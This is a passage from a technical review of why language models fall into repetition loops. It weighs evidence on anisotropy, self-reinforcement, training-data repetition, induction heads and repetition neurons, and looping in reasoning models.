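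Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes the most targeted of these methods. A program finds passages that repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters, and marks the first token of the first repeat. Training lowers the probability of that token and raises that of up to 20 plausible alternatives. Another loss term keeps the other tokens' scores close to their old values. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the loop rate in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy search, and test scores rose in both models.

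The developers usually stopped training early, when the alternatives outscored the marked token in only 35% of cases, because longer training often created new loops. Even after a successful round, other tokens could start new loops, so the developers sometimes repeated the whole procedure.

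## Whether anisotropy causes repetition

Losses that penalise repeated tokens reduce repetition without targeting the geometry of the hidden states, which fits poorly with Su and colleagues' claim that anisotropic token representations cause repetition. The claim is causal, so it can be tested on models in which anisotropy and repetition vary separately. Most of the results needed for this test date from 2022 and 2023, several of them from papers Su co-wrote, and they count against the claim. Anisotropy matters for repetition mainly because it makes contrastive search fail.

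### Four predictions

If crowding causes repetition loops, one would expect that

- spreading a model's representations apart makes it loop much less under the same decoding method;
- models with spread-out representations loop little, even under greedy search;
- models with crowded representations loop under every decoding method;
- a model that has learned not to loop has less crowded representations than before.

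SimCTG training spreads representations apart. In GPT-2 small it lowered the similarity within a text from 0.86 to 0.18, but diversity under greedy search rose only from 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.95 for human text.

Su and colleagues also measured repetition on human text, where the models could not fall into loops. They counted how often a model's most probable next token had already appeared in the text. This happened at 52.82% of positions with ordinary training and 51.66% with SimCTG, while the token that people actually wrote had already appeared at 36.19% of positions. SimCTG therefore closed 7% of the gap between ordinary training and human text. If similar vectors made a model predict the same tokens at different steps, spreading the vectors apart, as SimCTG does, should have closed much more of it.

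Models with spread-out representations also repeat themselves. GPT-2 Large has a within-sequence similarity of about 0.30, and Su and Collier measured the diversity of its output at 5.38% under greedy search, 4.04% under beam search and 93.61% under nucleus sampling. Pythia 1.4B, whose similarity drops sharply in its last layer, also repeats itself. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had Pythia models continue the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences with greedy search, and 82% of the continuations fell into repeating cycles.

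Anisotropy and repetition are only loosely connected in Meta's OPT models, where repetition changes with model size while isotropy stays roughly constant. Seven of the models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, have isotropy scores between 0.66 and 0.75. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that repetition under greedy search drops steeply as OPT models grow to 6.7 billion parameters, then levels off. Even the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

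Crowded models also do not loop under every decoding method. With nucleus sampling, the ordinarily trained GPT-2 small repeated itself barely more than people do. This is the weakest of the tests, because random sampling could hide a tendency to loop that crowding had produced, but it does show that crowding alone is not enough to make a model loop.

Finally, a model can loop much less while its token representations stay crowded. When Su and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with the unlikelihood loss, diversity under greedy search rose from 0.04 to 0.61. They still describe this model's representations as less distinct than the SimCTG model's, and say this is why contrastive search worked less well on it. In the same experiment, SimCTG's contrastive loss spread the representations but left the loops. These are single training runs of one small model, but the differences are too large to be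 noise.

### What remains of the claim

The strongest argument for Su and colleagues' view is that crowding makes the similarity penalty in contrastive search ineffective. On GPT-2 small, contrastive search reached a diversity of 0.24 after ordinary training and 0.95 after SimCTG. Crowding therefore does explain the loops that remain under contrastive search. But the tendency to loop exists before the penalty is applied, and it is just as strong in models where the penalty works.

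SimCTG changed little below the last layer, so high similarity between token representations in earlier layers might still cause repetition. The experiments on GPT-2 small do not rule this out. However, high similarity in the middle layers is so common in later models that it can hardly explain why some of them repeat themselves much more than others.

A narrower version of the claim that anisotropy causes repetition is sound. If a model represents two different contexts identically, it must make the same prediction in both, which can trap it in a loop. Average cosine similarity is a poor measure of this problem, because drift and outlier coordinates can raise it to 0.95 while the model still distinguishes contexts well.

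### Each repeat makes the next more likely

Xu and colleagues gave a different explanation, self-reinforcement. In "I love oranges. I love", the context already shows which word follows "I love", so the model may simply copy "oranges". To test this, they built inputs by repeating 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens 100 times each, then compared each token's probability in the repeats with its probability on first appearance.

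After a sentence had occurred once, more than 90% of its tokens became more probable. With further repeats, the average token probability and the share of tokens that greedy search would pick both rose until they reached a ceiling. The rise was faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which is a problem for greedy search because it produces such sentences.

It also explains why sampling usually escapes repetition loops. Sampled sentences are less probable at the start, and a random draw can interrupt a repeat. Suppose each token in a ten-token sentence has probability 0.9 on the next pass. Greedy search repeats the sentence with certainty, while sampling from the full vocabulary repeats it word for word with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Once the token probabilities reach 0.99, sampling repeats it with probability 0.90, so sampling has to break the loop early.

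Only about 0.02% of sentences in WikiText-103 repeat the one before, so the model has not learned to repeat itself from seeing people repeat whole sentences. The experiment is strong evidence about how loops persist but weaker evidence about how they start, because Xu and colleagues supplied the repeats themselves.

### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, looked for the cause in language itself. They simplified the model so that each word depends only on the previous one, which makes text a Markov chain. A matrix B holds the probability that word j follows word i, leaving out the token that ends the text. They defined the average repetition probability as

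R = Σ_k tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k

where the sum runs over loop lengths k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The trace, tr, adds up each word's probability of returning to itself, here after 2k steps, or twice round a loop of length k. The number ζn is how many different words can follow a word on average, and dividing by (ζn)^k averages over the possible paths.

Suppose each of two words is always followed by the other. Each has one successor, so ζn = 1, every term of the sum is 2, and R is infinite. If instead either word can be followed by itself or the other, each with probability 0.4, and the text ends with probability 0.2, then ζn = 2 and R is about 0.47. Greedy search always produces the first kind of chain, because it allows each word only one successor.

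Fu and colleagues then derived upper bounds on R. One rises with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which all words lead to it. If many words are likely to lead to the same word, the text easily returns to it and can repeat. In this theory, high frequency alone does not cause repetition.

Another limit on repetition falls as the transition probabilities become more even. By this reasoning, cutting off improbable words at a fixed temperature makes repetition slightly worse, because it concentrates probability on the remaining words. Consistent with this, Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from GPT-2 Large's full vocabulary gave slightly fewer repetitive passages than nucleus or top-k sampling.

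To reduce inflow, Fu and colleagues merged word pairs with a high transition probability, such as "involved in", into single tokens. They trained language models on WikiText-103 and tuned each method's sampling temperature until the perplexity of its text was close to that of human text. The share of duplicate n-grams was then 0.156 with merging and 0.191 with nucleus sampling, compared with 0.733 for greedy search. In German–English translation, the strongest merging cut the share of words that repeated a recent one from 0.088 to 0.043, but lowered BLEU from 0.352 to 0.335.

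The Markov chain leaves out the most important fact about real loops, which is that they become more probable as they repeat, as Xu and colleagues observed. In the chain, each word depends only on the one before it, so the tenth round of a loop is exactly as probable as the second. Fu and colleagues extended their result to models whose transitions deviate slightly from the chain, but only for random deviations that average out to zero, whereas repetition consistently raises the probability of the repeated words. Merging also did little when Li and colleagues tried it with greedy search, where rep-2 fell from 47.05 to 41.91.

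### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues, including Su, proposed that language models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. Ordinary writing contains a lot of harmless repetition, such as a general's rank that recurs throughout an article. For each of five datasets, they sorted the texts by rep-2, split them into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and their output was over ten times as repetitive as their training data.

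This correlation could have other causes, so Li and colleagues also changed how the model was trained. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides repeated phrases from attention during training, which forces the model to predict words without copying. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows rep-2 under greedy search.

| Training text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
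|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 47.05 | 38.33 | 9.78 | 3.56 |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 51.74 | 38.82 | 10.15 | 2.77 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 73.96 | 63.43 | 25.24 | 4.53 |

Hiding repeats removed most of the excess repetition, while hiding other tokens did not. This is much stronger causal evidence than anyone has for anisotropy. Hiding repeats also made prediction worse, raising perplexity on WikiText-103 from 21.98 to 28.26, because copying is often correct. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of a text's topic words from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of those words dropped noticeably. Doing the same for grammatical words such as "the" made no difference.

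Li and colleagues also argued that other remedies work because they penalise repetition in the data. To test this, they restricted ScaleGrad, a training method that favours words not yet in the text, to different sets of words. The full method lowered rep-2 from 47.05 to 12.49. Restricted to words that repeat, which are 19% of the total, it lowered rep-2 to 17.53. Restricted to a random 19% of words, it lowered rep-2 to 22.97, which is 70% of the full reduction. The repeated words matter more than others, but the test does not support the claim that they explain the method's success. Li and colleagues extended the argument to the contrastive training of Su and colleagues without testing it.

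The account also covers chat models. Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 of 47.79 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered it to 15.08, while fine-tuning on instructions that Li and colleagues built from WikiText-103 raised it to 54.10. Some of the difference may come from the kind of writing, since Alpaca consists of answers to requests and the other set consists of encyclopedia text.

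### Heads and neurons that copy

Researchers have also found parts of the network that copy earlier text, the best known being induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how one continues the sequence A B C A B. An earlier head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of C is marked as preceded by B. At the second B, the induction head attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of C. These heads can copy a sentence once it has appeared, and each repetition gives them more text to copy from.

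*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that switching off the top 3% of induction heads when a repetition began sharply reduced repetitive output, but switching off more heads brought the repetition back. Induction heads thus contribute to loops, but other mechanisms can still produce repetition when many of these heads are disabled.

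Feed-forward layers also play a part. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the text repeated. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect the pattern and the last-layer neurons reproduce it.

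Switching these neurons off at the start of a repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and hardly affected perplexity. Hiraoka and Inui therefore attribute about 30% of the problem to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained. Forcing the neurons on made models repeat themselves, but forcing random neurons on often did too.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports a similar experiment with directions in the hidden states instead of single neurons. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state into a few recognisable components, to find directions linked to repetition. Strengthening these directions increased repetition most in GPT-2 small, and less in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 small also has the most crowded final layer among the GPT-2 models,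 but three models are too few to show whether the two are related.

Mahaut and Franzon showed that a model can produce the same loop through different computations. They collected the cycles that Pythia models fell into after ordinary sentences, then built prompts containing two copies of each cycle. After ordinary sentences, Pythia 1.4B gave the repeated words a high probability from the beginning, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After the prompts with two copies, the probability started low and climbed quickly, and some heads worked against the repetition. Two heads supported the loop in both cases, but after ordinary sentences they became fully active only in the second cycle. Plausibly, something else starts a natural loop, and copying takes over once there is a repeat to copy.

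### Loops in reasoning models

Instruction tuning made loops rarer, but they returned with reasoning models. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Three of the seven task types are long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and the other four are reasoning puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers distinguished numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table gives the percentage of looping responses for some of the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier. They ran open models with moderate sampling and closed models with their default settings.

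| Model | Competition maths, all loops | Loop problems: numerical | Loop problems: statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67 | 17.14 | 44.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.67 | 14.00 | 36.00 |
| QwQ-32B | 0 | 24.29 | 5.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.33 | 18.86 | 10.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 0 | 20.57 | 1.71 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.33 | 13.71 | 8.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0 | 5.00 | 0.29 |
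| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0 | 4.43 | 0.29 |

The competition set seems to have 30 problems, so 3.33% is a single response. Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model and persisted even at a temperature of 1, while statement loops were mostly confined to reasoning models. Duan and colleagues saw no clear link between looping and model size overall. Among DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, however, the total looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion.

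Pipis and colleagues found the same trend with size on competition mathematics. Under greedy search, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

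They then showed how such errors could produce loops. Suppose the training text moves forward 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time, and moving forward means picking the right one of five paths. A model that has not learned which path is right spreads the 70% evenly and gives each path 14%. Starting over is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. Greedy search on this model therefore starts over every time, although on a perfectly trained model it would always move forward.

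To see whether this happens in practice, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to find its way through small graphs with five branches. With long branches, where the right choice is hard to learn, greedy search moved back and forth between two points and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. With shorter branches, the loops disappeared. Higher temperatures also reduced looping, but the model still needed far more steps than a perfect learner (an average of 67.4 against 24.6, in a version also trained on wrong turns).

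Pipis and colleagues note that the same failure arises whenever a model's representation merges contexts that need different actions. Their graph experiment supports this narrower form of the crowding claim, which concerns the distinctions a model needs for its next step. A model can lack those distinctions at any average cosine similarity.

In a second experiment, every branch was equally good, so the model faced no hard choice. It still learned slight preferences, and it kept them from one visit to the next. Under greedy search it kept trying the same branches and succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% under sampling. When Pipis and colleagues made the training examples favour unvisited branches, the loops under greedy search disappeared.

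Pipis and colleagues also found self-reinforcement in these models and could trace its source. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the model's probability of starting the loop again rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. A very small amount of repetitive training text can therefore teach a model to continue loops, which connects the findings of Xu and colleagues with those of Li and colleagues. These are toy problems. Pipis and colleagues also had to retrain the models after finding an error in how they had handled padding tokens, but the main conclusions held.

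### Hidden states during a loop

Duan and colleagues measured hidden-state similarity while a reasoning model was looping, which no test of the SimCTG claim had done. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" at the start of a paragraph, across successive rounds of a loop. The cosine similarity rose quickly in every round and approached 1, while the distance between the vectors fell to nearly zero. The probability of the next token rose at the same time.

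This measurement doesn't directly support the crowding claim, because it compares a token with its own later copies, while anisotropy is about the similarity of different tokens. Any loop would also produce this convergence, whatever started it. With each round, more of the text just before the "But" is identical to the text before the previous "But", so the network computes nearly the same vector from nearly the same input.

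The timing gives a little more evidence about cause and effect. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences into 200 clusters by their average final-layer state and tracked the order in which each response visited the clusters. Responses began cycling through the same few clusters, in differently worded sentences, before they repeated text word for word. During this phase, sentences that reconsider the problem, often opening with "But" or "Wait", were unusually common and received an unusual amount of attention.

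The researchers used this to build an alarm. A simple classifier scores each sentence's hidden state, and the alarm goes off when the running total of scores above the normal level passes a threshold. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76% of statement loops an average of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens early, and raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal responses.

Whole sentences thus become similar before the literal loop begins. But paraphrases should have similar hidden states, so the clusters may only reflect that the reasoning is going in circles. Duan and colleagues attribute the loop to the model getting stuck on the problem. They think it lasts because most of the attention goes to the first tokens and the latest 128. Once those 128 consist of repeats, the model mostly attends to its own repetition. Duan and colleagues did not change the hidden states or the attention to see whether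 the loop would still form.

To separate cause from effect, a researcher would have to push the hidden states of a response apart shortly before a loop begins, without changing the rest of the computation, and check whether the loop still appears. SimCTG is the closest existing intervention, but it acts during training and mainly on the last layer, and GPT-2 small still looped under greedy search after SimCTG training.
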